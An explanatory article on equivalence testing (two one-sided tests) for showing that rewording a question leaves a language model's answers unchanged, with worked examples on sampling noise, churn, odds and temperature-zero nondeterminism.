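# Equivalence testing for showing that rewording a question leaves a language model's answers unchanged

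## Why finding no significant difference does not show that wording is irrelevant

Equivalence testing is a statistical method for showing that two quantities differ by less than an amount that matters. It originated in drug research, psychologists later adopted it, and people who evaluate language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, have begun to use it. In a common experiment, a researcher asks a model a question, rewords it, asks again, and compares the answers. If the answers change, then the measurement of whatever the researcher wanted to study, such as factual knowledge or political leaning, is mixed with an effect of the wording. If they stay the same, the measurement looks more reliable, and some readers will take this as a sign that the model holds a stable view. Researchers therefore have good reason to want to report that rewording made no difference. They often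 base this claim on a non-significant result from a significance test, which is not enough to support it.

A phrasing is one exact wording of a question as the model receives it, and a paraphrase is another phrasing meant to ask the same thing. For example, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' output, pairs "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." with "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Few people would see any difference between the two requests, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a given model treats them alike.

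One answer to each phrasing shows very little, because a model usually does not give the same answer every time. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how much the picks vary. For a yes/no question, each phrasing has an answer distribution under fixed sampling settings, such as 80% "yes" and 20% "no". Researchers usually cannot look up this distribution, so they estimate it by asking the same phrasing many times in fresh conversations and counting the answers.

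The variation can be large. Bellibatlu and colleagues had each grading model rate the coherence of the same summaries twice, from one to five, under an unchanged instruction. DeepSeek's V4 Flash gave the same rating both times for only 67% of the summaries. Under a reworded instruction, agreement was 61.6%. Most of the disagreement under the reworded instruction therefore arises without any rewording, but someone who saw only the 61.6% figure would have attributed it to the wording.

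The answer shift is the difference in the probability of a given answer between two phrasings, in percentage points. Observed frequencies also vary because the researcher samples only a finite number of answers, and this variation is called sampling noise. The statistical problem is to tell a real answer shift from sampling noise.

### A gap of four points

Suppose a researcher asks a model a yes/no question 200 times in phrasing A and 200 times in phrasing B. The model answers "yes" 164 times (82%) to phrasing A and 156 times (78%) to phrasing B. The observed shift, A's rate minus B's, is +4 percentage points.

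The standard tool here is a difference test. It starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the test tries to reject, and in a difference test the null hypothesis is that the answer shift is exactly zero. The next ingredient is the standard error, which measures how far an observed gap typically strays from the true one through sampling noise. For two independent samples it is the square root of the sum of two terms, each of them a phrasing's "yes" rate times its "no" rate, divided by the number of answers:

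√(0.82 × 0.18 / 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 200) ≈ 0.040

That is 4.0 points, so the observed gap is one standard error from zero. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis were true. Here it is about 0.32. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05, which limits false alarms to about one in twenty when the true shift is zero. This result is therefore far from significant.

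A 95% confidence interval is a more useful summary of the same data. It runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed gap to 1.96 above it, here from −3.8 to +11.8 points. Intervals built this way contain the true shift in about 95% of repeated experiments. The interval also contains exactly the shifts that a test at the 5% level would not reject.

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a positive result when that result is correct. For a difference test, a positive result means "there is a shift", so its power is the probability of detecting a real shift of a given size. If the true "yes" rates were 80% and 70%, an experiment with 200 answers per phrasing would detect the difference about 64% of the time.

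### From "not rejected" to "does not matter"

A test that fails to reject a zero shift does not show that the shift is zero, or that the model's answers are unaffected by wording.

The premise is fine as long as no one overstates it. *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists (Lakens, 2017), explains that a p-value above the threshold formally allows only the conclusion that the data are not surprising, assuming the null hypothesis is true.

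A p-value of 0.32 does not show that there is no shift, because many other hypotheses fit the data at least as well. Suppose A's true "yes" rate exceeds B's by 8 points. The observed gap of 4 points is one standard error below 8 and one standard error above 0, so the p-value against a shift of 8 points is also 0.32. Concluding that the shift is zero is therefore no more justified than concluding that it is 8 points. The confidence interval runs from −3.8 to +11.8, so it includes both values, and the value that fits the data best is 4.

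Even if the true shift between A and B were exactly zero, that would not show that the model's answers are invariant to wording. A and B are only two of the many ways to ask one question, and a study is usually about many questions. A model can answer A and B alike and give quite different answers to phrasing C.

The inference is also easier to draw from a bad experiment, which is probably its worst flaw. If a rewording lowers the "yes" rate from 80% to 70%, a difference test with 20 answers per phrasing has about 11% power, so it misses the drop roughly nine times in ten. The table gives the chance of a miss for larger samples and the half-width of the 95% interval a researcher would typically get, both from the usual normal approximation.

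| Answers per phrasing | Chance of missing a true fall from 80% to 70% | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89% | ± 27 points |
| 50 | 79% | ± 17 points |
| 100 | 62% | ± 12 points |
| 200 | 36% | ± 8 points |
| 500 | 4% | ± 5 points |

If a nonsignificant result counted as proof of no effect, a researcher hoping to report a robust model would do best to stop at 20 answers, because a smaller experiment is less likely to detect a real difference. But the interval in the first row is consistent with both a perfectly stable model and one whose answers shift by a quarter.

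*AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of novelty in model outputs, used samples this small in its paraphrase check, with 10 responses from each model per wording. The check tested whether different wordings rank the models in the same order. Few pairs of wordings met the paper's criterion, and *AlienBench* acknowledges that sampling noise may be part of the reason. Noise made robustness harder to show because the check required positive evidence of agreement. With a difference test on the same responses, noise would have made the benchmark look more robust, because it makes real differences harder to detect.

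Bellibatlu and colleagues handle the problem better than most by computing a minimum detectable effect for each combination of grading model and task. This is the smallest effect that the combination could have distinguished from zero with 80% power. Of the 87 combinations they consider fit to interpret, 36 have an estimate smaller than this minimum, and they label these "uninformative rather than null". The label fits, for example, a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash asked to pick the better of two responses. Its estimated loss of self-agreement from rewording is 0.000, meaning that the model agreed with itself across wordings as often as across repeats of the same wording. But the 95% interval runs from −0.038 to +0.038, so it includes a loss almost twice as large as 0.02, the paper's own threshold for a practically meaningful effect.

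*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies whether models attend first to a living being or to an object when both are at risk. A model reworded its 285 prompts, two other models checked the rewrites, and 262 prompts remained. Across four models, the paper reports "no statistically reliable shift" under paraphrase, which is accurate because it means only that the test detected no shift. Careful wording like this helps a little, but someone citing the result may shorten it to "paraphrasing has no effect", a claim that only sufficiently narrow confidence intervals could justify.

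Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, say that equivalence tests have superseded the "power approach", which uses a test's high power to argue that a nonsignificant result rules out a large difference. Suppose an experiment used 390 answers per phrasing, enough for 90% power to detect a fall from 80% to 70%. A researcher could argue that the test would very likely have detected a shift that large, so a nonsignificant result means the shift must be smaller than 10 points. This argument is much better than inferring no effect from nonsignificance alone, and researchers were once advised to use it.

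The power argument is weak because power depends on the plan of an experiment and not on its results. Suppose that, out of 390 answers per phrasing, 312 are "yes" for A and 290 are "yes" for B. The gap is 5.6 points and p is about 0.06, so the result is non-significant and the power argument would rule out a shift of 10 points. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.2 to +11.5 points, so the data are still compatible with a 10-point shift.

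### What happens with enough answers

With more data, the test misses fewer real differences but can flag ones too small to matter. Suppose the researcher in the running example had collected 800 answers per phrasing and observed the same rates, 82% and 78%. The standard error would halve to 2.0 points and p would drop to about 0.045. The difference would now be "significant", and by the usual habit the researcher would report that the model is sensitive to wording, even though only the sample size had changed, not the model or the observed gap.

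Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, two versions of a question about Ronald Fisher. The first was "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and the second changed only "RA" to "R.A." For each of several sample sizes, they ran 100 comparisons with Fisher's exact test, a difference test for counts, and as a control they compared the first phrasing with itself. As the samples grew, the p-values for the reworded question diverged drastically from those of the control. With 168,700 answers per phrasing, the "yes" rates were 0.870 and 0.948, a gap of about 80 standard errors, and the p-value was effectively zero.

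The paper is inconsistent about the wording of the second question. Its text gives the version above, but the caption of the figure with the results has the question end in "Was he a great man?" If the caption is right, the wording changed along with the two full stops, and the 7.8 points cannot be attributed to the full stops alone. The caption is probably wrong, because when the paper returns to the example later, both versions end in "a great man" and it attributes the rejection to the full stops alone. Still, the exact size of their effect is somewhat uncertain.

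Acharyya and colleagues describe such rejections as statistically but not operationally significant, because to most English speakers the two questions are the same. The edit is trivial, but the shift in answers is less obviously so. The share of "no" answers fell from 13% to about 5%, and a pollster would be alarmed to get that from a change of punctuation. The example shows that an edit that carries no meaning can move an answer distribution by a real amount, so it is a poor illustration of a test flagging a trivial difference. It also shows how much the test result depends on sample size. With 168,700 answers per phrasing, even a shift of a quarter of a point would have been statistically significant, though almost nobody would care about it. With 20 answers per phrasing, the test would usually have found no significant difference in this same pair.

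Huge samples are practical with language models. Acharyya and colleagues generated some 20 million answers for a follow-up experiment, in which they tried out a test that compares a new phrasing with a set of rewordings the user regards as harmless. Generating the answers took about 100 hours on a single graphics processor and cost roughly $200, or about a thousandth of a cent per answer, far less than recruiting a patient for a medical study.

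Large studies of prompt wording therefore tend to find significant effects everywhere. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) fits a separate regression for each pair of model and question set, and the category of prompt variation has a significant effect in every one. The p-value is about 10⁻¹⁸ for the model Gemma on the exam questions of MMLU and below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for Llama on the value questions of ValueBench. Such p-values leave little doubt that the answers shifted, but they don't measure how far, because a p-value shrinks both when the shift grows and when the number of answers grows.

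A language model computes its probabilities from the exact sequence of characters it receives, so rewording a question will, barring coincidence, change those probabilities, though perhaps only in the sixth decimal place. Harms and Lakens note more generally that an effect of exactly zero is often implausible, though it remains a useful model for comparison. An exception arises when researchers set the software to return the single most probable answer every time. For a yes/no question, the shift between two phrasings is then either 0 or 100 percentage points, and a shift of exactly zero on a given question is quite plausible.

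With ordinary random sampling, the difference test's null hypothesis, that the shift is exactly zero, is almost certainly false. Whether the test rejects it depends heavily on how many answers the researcher collected. The shift could still be large after a non-significant result or negligible after a significant one. A difference test does not test whether the shift is big enough to matter, which is what the researcher wanted to know, at any sample size.

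### Where the remedy comes from

Medical researchers faced this problem earlier. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to the custom of calling a clinical trial "negative" when it found no significant difference between treatments. Their recent example was a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. A calculation reported with the trial suggested that it needed 1,800 patients, but it had only 100. If the difference that the trialists considered worthwhile existed, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. The trialists concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval allowed the cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points.

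This case was not unusual. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 *New England Journal of Medicine* trials that had found no significant difference. Only 30% of the trials were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness. Even many non-significant results together do not show that there is no effect. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five reached significance on their own, but the pooled results of all 24 showed that the drugs cut mortality by 22%. Doctors had meanwhile been slow to appreciate the treatment. Many small paraphrase studies could likewise each find no significant difference even if rewording consistently shifted the answers.

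Altman and Bland advised quantifying the association and looking at the confidence interval. Lakens traces the formal test, equivalence testing, to pharmacokinetics, the study of what the body does with a drug, where researchers sometimes want to show that a new, cheaper medicine works as well as an existing one. A difference test would be unsuitable for this purpose, because a regulator who accepted "no significant difference" as proof of sameness would make approval easiest for the manufacturer with the smallest and least careful trial.

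An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first fixes a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter for the claim. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least δ in either direction, and the data must provide evidence against it. The standard version, TOST, uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. A small or noisy experiment therefore fails to establish equivalence, as it should. In the running example, the interval reaches up to +11.8 points, so a researcher who considers a 10-point shift too large to ignore cannot claim that the answers stayed unchanged, even though p = 0.32.

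Thirty years after the BMJ note, researchers still often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles of one psychology journal and reports that nearly all of them rested on a non-significant test. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* reports that over 72% of the abstracts in top economics journals that mention a non-significant finding present it as the absence of a meaningful relationship. In 2026, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner were still arguing against this misreading to life scientists in *Beyond “non-significant” results*. According to a University of Oxford news item about their paper, the misreading occurs in around half of research papers and conference presentations, but the item gives no method for that figure, so it is best treated as an impression.

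Research on language models is starting to address this problem. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that anyone who claims two measurement conditions agree needs an equivalence test, and that observing no effect is not enough. The paper compares three pairs of methods for measuring a model's confidence on 198 difficult science questions, with an equivalence margin fixed in advance. For two of the pairs, the confidence interval included zero, which researchers would traditionally have reported as no difference, but the equivalence test was inconclusive for all three.

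## What "unchanged answers" can mean

Every equivalence test needs a margin, which is a limit on a particular quantity. With one yes/no question and two phrasings, the obvious quantity is the answer shift. But most studies of rewording cover many questions, often with more than two possible answers, and "the answers did not change" can then refer to several quantities. One can be zero while another is large, so a researcher has to choose the quantity before the margin.

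### One question

When a question has only two possible answers, one number describes the whole change, because any rise in "yes" is matched by an equal fall in "no". With three or more answers, the shift in one answer doesn't show how the others changed. Suppose a model answers phrasing A with 50% "yes", 30% "no" and 20% "not sure", and phrasing B with 50% "yes", 10% "no" and 40% "not sure". The share of "yes" is the same for both, but "no" has fallen by 20 percentage points and "not sure" has risen by 20.

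The total variation distance captures such changes. If p(c) and q(c) are the probabilities of answer c under the two phrasings, it is

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

where the sum runs over all possible answers. In the example it is ½ × (0 + 20 + 20) = 20 points. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common, and for a yes/no question it equals the size of the answer shift. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, use it to compare a model's classifications of different texts, but the same formula works for two phrasings.

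Errica and colleagues use another measure for sensitivity to rewording. They average the model's answer probabilities over 30 prompts with the same meaning and compute the entropy of that average, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the possible answers. A model that answered every phrasing with 50% "yes" and 50% "no" would therefore get the highest possible sensitivity score, even though the wording made no difference. Errica and colleagues avoid most of this problem by running their models at temperature zero, where nearly all the spread comes from the wording.

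Free-text answers need to be compared by meaning, because a model rarely writes the same sentence twice. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which an exact-text comparison would treat as entirely different answers. They turn each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and check whether answers to different prompts resemble each other less than answers to the same prompt do. Their method is a difference test, and it can detect only shifts in meaning that the chosen similarity measure picks up.

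A simpler criterion is whether the most frequent answer stays the same. It suits someone who runs the model at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable continuation. But it is crude, because a move from 51% "yes" to 49% changes the most frequent answer, while a move from 95% to 55% does not. *POSIX* (2024), an index of prompt sensitivity, counts a model as sensitive if the probability of a response varies notably across phrasings, even if the model gives that same response every time.

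The size of a shift also depends on the temperature. Suppose a model picks "yes" or "no" in a single step and, at temperature 1, says "yes" to wording A 60% of the time and to wording B 40% of the time. At temperature 0.2, the rates become 88% and 12%, so the shift grows from 20 points to 77. If the rates at temperature 1 are 90% and 70%, lowering the temperature to 0.2 instead shrinks the shift from 20 points to 1.4. A finding that answers are unchanged therefore applies only to the sampling settings used in the experiment.

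### Many questions, and shifts that cancel

The usual summary for a set of questions is the average signed shift, which can be zero even when every question shifts a lot. Suppose a rewording shifts 50 questions by +20 points and another 50 by −20. The average is zero, so a difference test on it finds no significant difference. An equivalence test on the average will also pass with enough questions. The 95% interval for the average runs from about −4 to +4 points with these 100, and adding more questions of the same kind can make it arbitrarily narrow.

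The average absolute shift, which drops the signs before averaging, is 20 points here. Another option is churn, the share of questions whose recorded outcome changes between two conditions, regardless of direction. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), which gives language models a personality test, calls churn "paraphrase sensitivity" and computes it as one minus the share of items that the model answers the same way after paraphrasing.

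The table shows these quantities for three imaginary models, each answering 100 yes/no questions. For churn, the researcher records one randomly sampled answer per phrasing. The column next to churn shows the churn from asking the same phrasing twice, averaged over A and B.

| "Yes" rates under A and B | Average shift | Average absolute shift | Churn, A against B | Churn, same phrasing twice | Most frequent answer changes |
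|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% on half the questions, 40% and 60% on the rest | 0 | 20 points | 52% | 48% | on all questions |
| 90% and 70% on half the questions, 70% and 90% on the rest | 0 | 20 points | 34% | 30% | on none |
| 51% and 49% on all questions | +2 points | 2 points | 50% | 50% | on all questions |

A two-point shift can change a model's most frequent answer to every question if its answers are almost evenly split, while shifts of 20 points can leave all of its most frequent answers unchanged if it gives one answer to each question far more often than the others.

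Testing the average signed shift is appropriate when a researcher reports only a model's total score on a benchmark, because opposite changes on individual questions cancel out in that score too. The same cancellation makes it the wrong test for showing that the model gives the same answers.

*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports gains and losses in accuracy that largely cancelled out. Two language models rewrote benchmark items in five controlled ways, such as replacing words with synonyms or making the style more formal, and nine other models answered the rewritten items. On BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3-8B fell by only 0.12% overall, but it rose by 1.92% with the formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. These are percentages of the original accuracy, about 41%, so each change is less than one percentage point.

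Larger shifts appeared in parts of the benchmark. When the rewriting models were asked to switch between active and passive voice, the accuracy of Google's Gemma3-12B fell by 7.34% on questions about disability and rose by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation. Some of this may be due to bad paraphrases. Chataigner and colleagues filtered the rewrites automatically, but human annotators who checked a sample accepted only 43% of the voice changes that had passed the filter. A rewrite that changed or dropped content could shift the answers for reasons unrelated to wording.

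Chataigner and colleagues used a paired t-test to check whether the average change in correctness across items differs from zero. They warn that a non-significant result does not mean the model is insensitive to paraphrases, because changes in opposite directions can cancel. They go too far when they add that such a result "simply means" that changes occur in both directions. It could also come from a model that hardly changed, or from a consistent shift that the test was too weak to detect. The t-test alone cannot distinguish these cases, but churn or the average absolute shift would help.

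Averaging over models can hide changes in the same way. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), which studies whether models follow instructions such as an exact word count, computes compliance for a pooled set of models and for each model separately. If the pooled rate stays the same after rewording, every model may be stable, or some may have improved while others got worse.

Absolute shifts do not cancel, but sampling noise inflates their average. The noise pushes some observed shifts up and others down, which roughly averages out when researchers keep the signs, but all of it counts as change when they drop them. If a model's true "yes" rate is 80% under both phrasings of every question, the average absolute shift is still about 3 points with 200 answers per phrasing and about 14 points with 10. *AlienBench* reports a mean absolute difference between wordings, and because its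 samples are small, part of any such difference is probably noise. The total variation distance has the same upward bias. Researchers can estimate the bias by comparing two batches of answers to the same phrasing.

### Churn

The largest collection of data on churn covers compressed models, not paraphrases. Compression stores a model's internal numbers with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and developers often claim that it barely affects quality. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered public item-by-item results for 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The median churn in correctness was 12.0%, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. The median of the ratios for individual comparisons was 3.85, excluding comparisons with no net change.

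In 145 of the comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these it got different items right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 items, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Singh cautions that such an exact balance is more likely to occur by chance on a small test.

The factor of five would not necessarily hold for paraphrases. Churn is always at least as large as the net change, but how much larger depends on the length of the test. If 12% of outcomes change and each change is equally likely to go either way, the net change will typically be about 2 points on a test of 200 items and about 0.2 points on a test of 20,000. The ratio of churn to net change is then ten times as large on the longer test, although the model is no less stable. With paraphrases too, a score can stay the same while many answers change.

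A model's accuracy can stay almost the same while its answers become much more consistent under paraphrase. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. On 158 yes/no questions, the number of answers that flipped under paraphrase fell from 23 (14.6%) to 7 (4.4%), while the number of correct answers went from 133 to 130.

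A model can also be consistent without being accurate. In one comparison by Errica and colleagues, Llama 3 was less sensitive to rewording when sorting scientific texts by field than when classifying questions by the kind of answer they call for (0.043 against 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1). But its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was lower on the scientific texts (0.63 against 0.85).

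Studies that test several paraphrases of each question often report the share of questions that get more than one answer. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model gave at least two different answers across the paraphrases of 15% to 30% of multiple-choice questions. Adding paraphrases can raise this share but never lower it, so figures from studies with different numbers of paraphrases are not comparable.

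Churn also depends on which outcome the researcher records. Singh compared two compressed versions of the same model on grade-school maths problems. Their accuracy differed by 0.58 percentage points, but one was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of the problems, and their answers differed on 28.7%. The last figure is higher because the two versions can give different wrong answers to the same problem.

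The format of an answer can change while its content stays the same. *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) asked models to sort news snippets into four categories and return the result in JSON. After one paraphrase of the instructions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still chose the same category for 94% of the snippets, but the share of responses that contained valid JSON fell from 98.6% to 31.2%. A researcher studying how the model classifies news could treat the answers as nearly unchanged, but a program that has to read the JSON would fail on most of them.

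Maiti and Chowdhury also ran the original instructions three times, and Qwen chose the same category all three times for 97.7% of the snippets. The answer probabilities determine how often answers change without any rewording. If a model says "yes" with probability p to phrasing A and q to phrasing B, an answer to A differs from an answer to B with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers to the same phrasing differ with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), averaged over A and B. The first probability exceeds the second by (p − q)².

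A shift of 20 points therefore adds only 4 points of churn, as in the table, and a shift of 10 points adds 1. Most of the churn in randomly sampled single answers reflects how evenly the model's answers are split. To detect shifts, a researcher should collect many answers per phrasing and compare the rates.

### Percentage points or odds

The size of a shift also depends on whether it is measured in probability or in odds. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of not getting it. For the question about Ronald Fisher, the "yes" rate rose 7.8 percentage points, from 0.870 to 0.948, and the odds of "yes" rose from 6.7 to 18.2, a factor of about 2.7. A rise from 0.50 to 0.578 is also 7.8 points, but it multiplies the odds by only about 1.4.

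Odds are closer than probabilities to how a model produces an answer. The model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If there are only two candidates, the logarithm of the odds at temperature 1 is the difference between their logits. A rewording that adds a fixed amount to this difference multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever they were before, but its effect in percentage points depends heavily on the starting probability, p. For small changes, the probability shifts by about p(1 − p) times the added amount. Adding 0.1 moves an answer at 50% by about 2.5 points and an answer at 99% by about 0.1 points.

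Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *Beyond Reproducibility* while studying rounding errors in repeated runs of the same prompt. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, but the probabilities varied noticeably between about 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. A model can therefore look very stable in percentage points just because its answers are close to unanimous.

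Percentage points suit claims about how often something happens, such as the share of users who get a different answer or the change in a survey result. Odds are better for rare answers. If a rewording raises the rate of dangerous advice from 0.1% to 1%, the 0.9-point shift would fall within most margins stated in points, even though users now get dangerous advice ten times as often. Odds also make a rewording's effect easier to compare across questions with different starting rates, because an answer given 98% of the time cannot rise by more than 2 points.

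Odds are hard to estimate when the probability of an answer is near 0 or 1. If all 200 answers to a phrasing are "yes", the estimated odds of "yes" are infinite. A large change in the odds can also be irrelevant in practice, as when an answer's probability rises from one in ten million to one in a million.

### What varies, and what the claim is about

An observed shift can mislead because the model's answers are random, because the researcher tested only some of the relevant questions, and because those questions could be reworded in many other ways. Collecting more answers reduces only the first uncertainty. In the example with 50 shifts of +20 and 50 of −20, a million answers per phrasing would measure the shift on each question almost exactly. But the average over these 100 questions would still have a standard error of 2 points as an estimate of the average shift on questions of the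 same kind. That error doesn't matter if the claim is only about these 100 questions.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* calculates its 95% intervals for the effect of paraphrasing by repeatedly resampling its 34 families of related questions, so the intervals reflect how much the result could change with a different selection of families. The paper has less information about variation between paraphrases, because each question had only one rewrite and the same model wrote them all. If the answers to a question shifted, the data cannot show whether another rewrite would have had the same effect. The paper therefore limits its conclusion to the rewrites it tested.

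Researchers can sometimes avoid sampling answers. Anyone who runs an open model can read the probability of each next token directly, and some commercial services report it for the most likely tokens. If the model answers a question in one word, reading these probabilities once for each phrasing can replace thousands of sampled answers. This gives the shift between the two phrasings almost exactly, so researchers can check whether it is within the margin without a statistical test. They need statistical inference only to draw conclusions about other questions and other paraphrases.

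Researchers who read the probability of "yes" directly from the model may have to add up the probabilities of several tokens, because "Yes", "yes" and "YES" may be different tokens. They also have to use the probabilities for the temperature at which people will use the model. This method does not work directly for a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, because the probability of "yes" then depends on that reasoning. The overall probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, which researchers can usually only estimate by sampling.

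Even direct readings of a model's probabilities differ slightly from run to run. Fu and colleagues ran four models on single processors, 50 times per prompt, each time alongside other prompts. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% had probabilities that varied by less than 0.01% across the runs, while for roughly 1% the variation reached 5%. The 90% figure overstates how stable the readings are, because most of these tokens had probabilities near zero, where there is little room to vary. The variation was largest at middling probabilities, where a yes/no question often lands, so averaging a few readings is worthwhile if the shift is close to the margin.

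### Why temperature zero does not remove the problem

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a popular setting that in principle removes randomness and makes one answer per phrasing enough. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, at temperature zero, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs to identical prompts about a quarter of the time, and Meta's llama3.1-8b did so less than a tenth of the time. These figures count any difference in the text, so the meaning presumably changed less often.

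The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the sum of several numbers can depend slightly on the order of addition. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that most of the variation comes from changes in the number of requests a server handles at once, which depends on demand (Willison, 2025). Many people had blamed parallel processing, in which a chip adds results in whatever order its parts finish. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the server combines a user's prompt with other people's prompts in a batch, and that the size of the batch can change the order in which the software adds the numbers. The calculation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch, but users do not control which batch their prompt ends up in.

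The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change the top choice when two tokens have almost the same score, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. Rewording can also change the top choice in these cases, so a study at temperature zero may attribute a change to the wording when the server caused it.

Researchers who run their own models can use SGLang, a program for running language models, in a mode that makes the result independent of the batch. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), this mode slows the model down by about 34% on average. Researchers who depend on a commercial service can instead send the original phrasing several times and count how often the answer changes without any rewording. Ideally, they would mix these repeats in with the paraphrases so that all of them run under the same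 server load.

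## Two one-sided tests, step by step

To run TOST, a researcher first chooses the quantity that should stay unchanged and the margin δ, then does two ordinary significance tests, one against each edge of the margin instead of against zero. Most of the examples below use a margin of 10 percentage points for illustration, but a real study has to justify its own.

### The two null hypotheses

Let s be the true answer shift between phrasings A and B, meaning A's "yes" rate minus B's. The answers are equivalent if s lies between −δ and +δ. Equivalence can be false in two ways, and each gets its own null hypothesis:

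- Lower null hypothesis: s ≤ −δ, so A's rate is below B's by at least the margin.
- Upper null hypothesis: s ≥ +δ, so A's rate is above B's by at least the margin.

If d is the observed shift and SE its standard error, the two test statistics are

z_lower = (d + δ) / SE

z_upper = (d − δ) / SE

The statistics z_lower and z_upper measure how many standard errors separate the observed shift from each edge of the margin. The researcher rejects the lower null hypothesis if z_lower is at least 1.645, and the upper one if z_upper is at most −1.645. If the true shift were exactly at an edge, sampling noise would put the observed shift 1.645 or more standard errors inside that edge only 5% of the time. The researcher can claim equivalence only after rejecting both null hypotheses.

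The running example has 200 answers per phrasing, an observed shift of +4 points and a standard error of 4.0 points. With a margin of 10 points, z_lower is 14/4.0 = 3.5, which gives a p-value of 0.0002. The researcher can therefore reject a shift of −10 points or less. But z_upper is −6/4.0 = −1.5, with a p-value of 0.07, so the researcher cannot reject a shift of +10 points or more.

The TOST p-value is the larger of the two one-sided p-values, here 0.07, because if the test with the larger p-value rejects, the other one does too. The difference test on the same data gave p = 0.32, so 200 answers per phrasing show neither that the wording matters nor that its effect is smaller than 10 points.

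The procedure also works for averages, such as ratings on a scale, with a t distribution in place of the normal one. Lakens gives an example from a replication of a psychology experiment. The original experiment had found that people who had seen organic food made harsher moral judgments than a control group. In the replication, the 95 people in the control group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale, and the 89 in the organic-food group averaged 5.22. With a margin of 0.384 scale points, the two test statistics were 3.14 and −2.69, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.004. The replicators could therefore reject any difference of 0.384 points or more in either direction, which is much more informative than reporting that the difference was "not significant".

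### Why two tests at 5% need no correction

TOST runs two significance tests but needs no correction for multiple testing, because it requires both to reject. Researchers who run two tests usually have to set a stricter threshold for each to keep the overall error rate at 5%, since two tests give two chances of a false alarm.

The error to control is claiming equivalence when the true shift is at least as large as the margin. In that case, exactly one of the two null hypotheses is true, because a shift cannot be both −δ or less and +δ or more. To claim equivalence, the researcher would have to reject that true hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other test to reject too can only make the error rarer. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because the overall null hypothesis is the union of two regions, and claiming equivalence requires the intersection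 of two rejections.

For example, suppose the true "yes" rates are 80% and 70%, a shift of exactly 10 points. With 200 answers per phrasing, the upper test wrongly rejects about 5% of the time, and the lower test nearly always rejects in those cases too, so the overall rate of wrongly claiming equivalence is about 4.9%. With 20 answers per phrasing, the standard error is typically about 14 points. The observed shift would then have to be above +12 points to pass one test and below −12 to pass the other. Both can't be true, so an experiment this small almost never leads to a claim of equivalence, whether or not the phrasings are equivalent.

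The same argument applies to any claim that several things are all equivalent. A researcher who wants to show that ten questions all stay within the margin can test each one at 5%, provided that all ten must pass. If the researcher instead wants to make a claim about only the questions that passed, the tests need a correction for multiple testing.

### Why the interval is 90% and not 95%

The upper test rejects when d + 1.645 × SE is at most δ, and the lower test rejects when d − 1.645 × SE is at least −δ. These two expressions are the ends of the 90% confidence interval. A researcher can therefore skip the z statistics, compute the 90% interval, and claim equivalence if it lies between −δ and δ.

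TOST at the 5% level uses a 90% interval because the interval leaves out 5% on each side, and each of the two tests concerns only one side. Requiring the 95% interval to lie within the margin is the same as running TOST at 2.5%.

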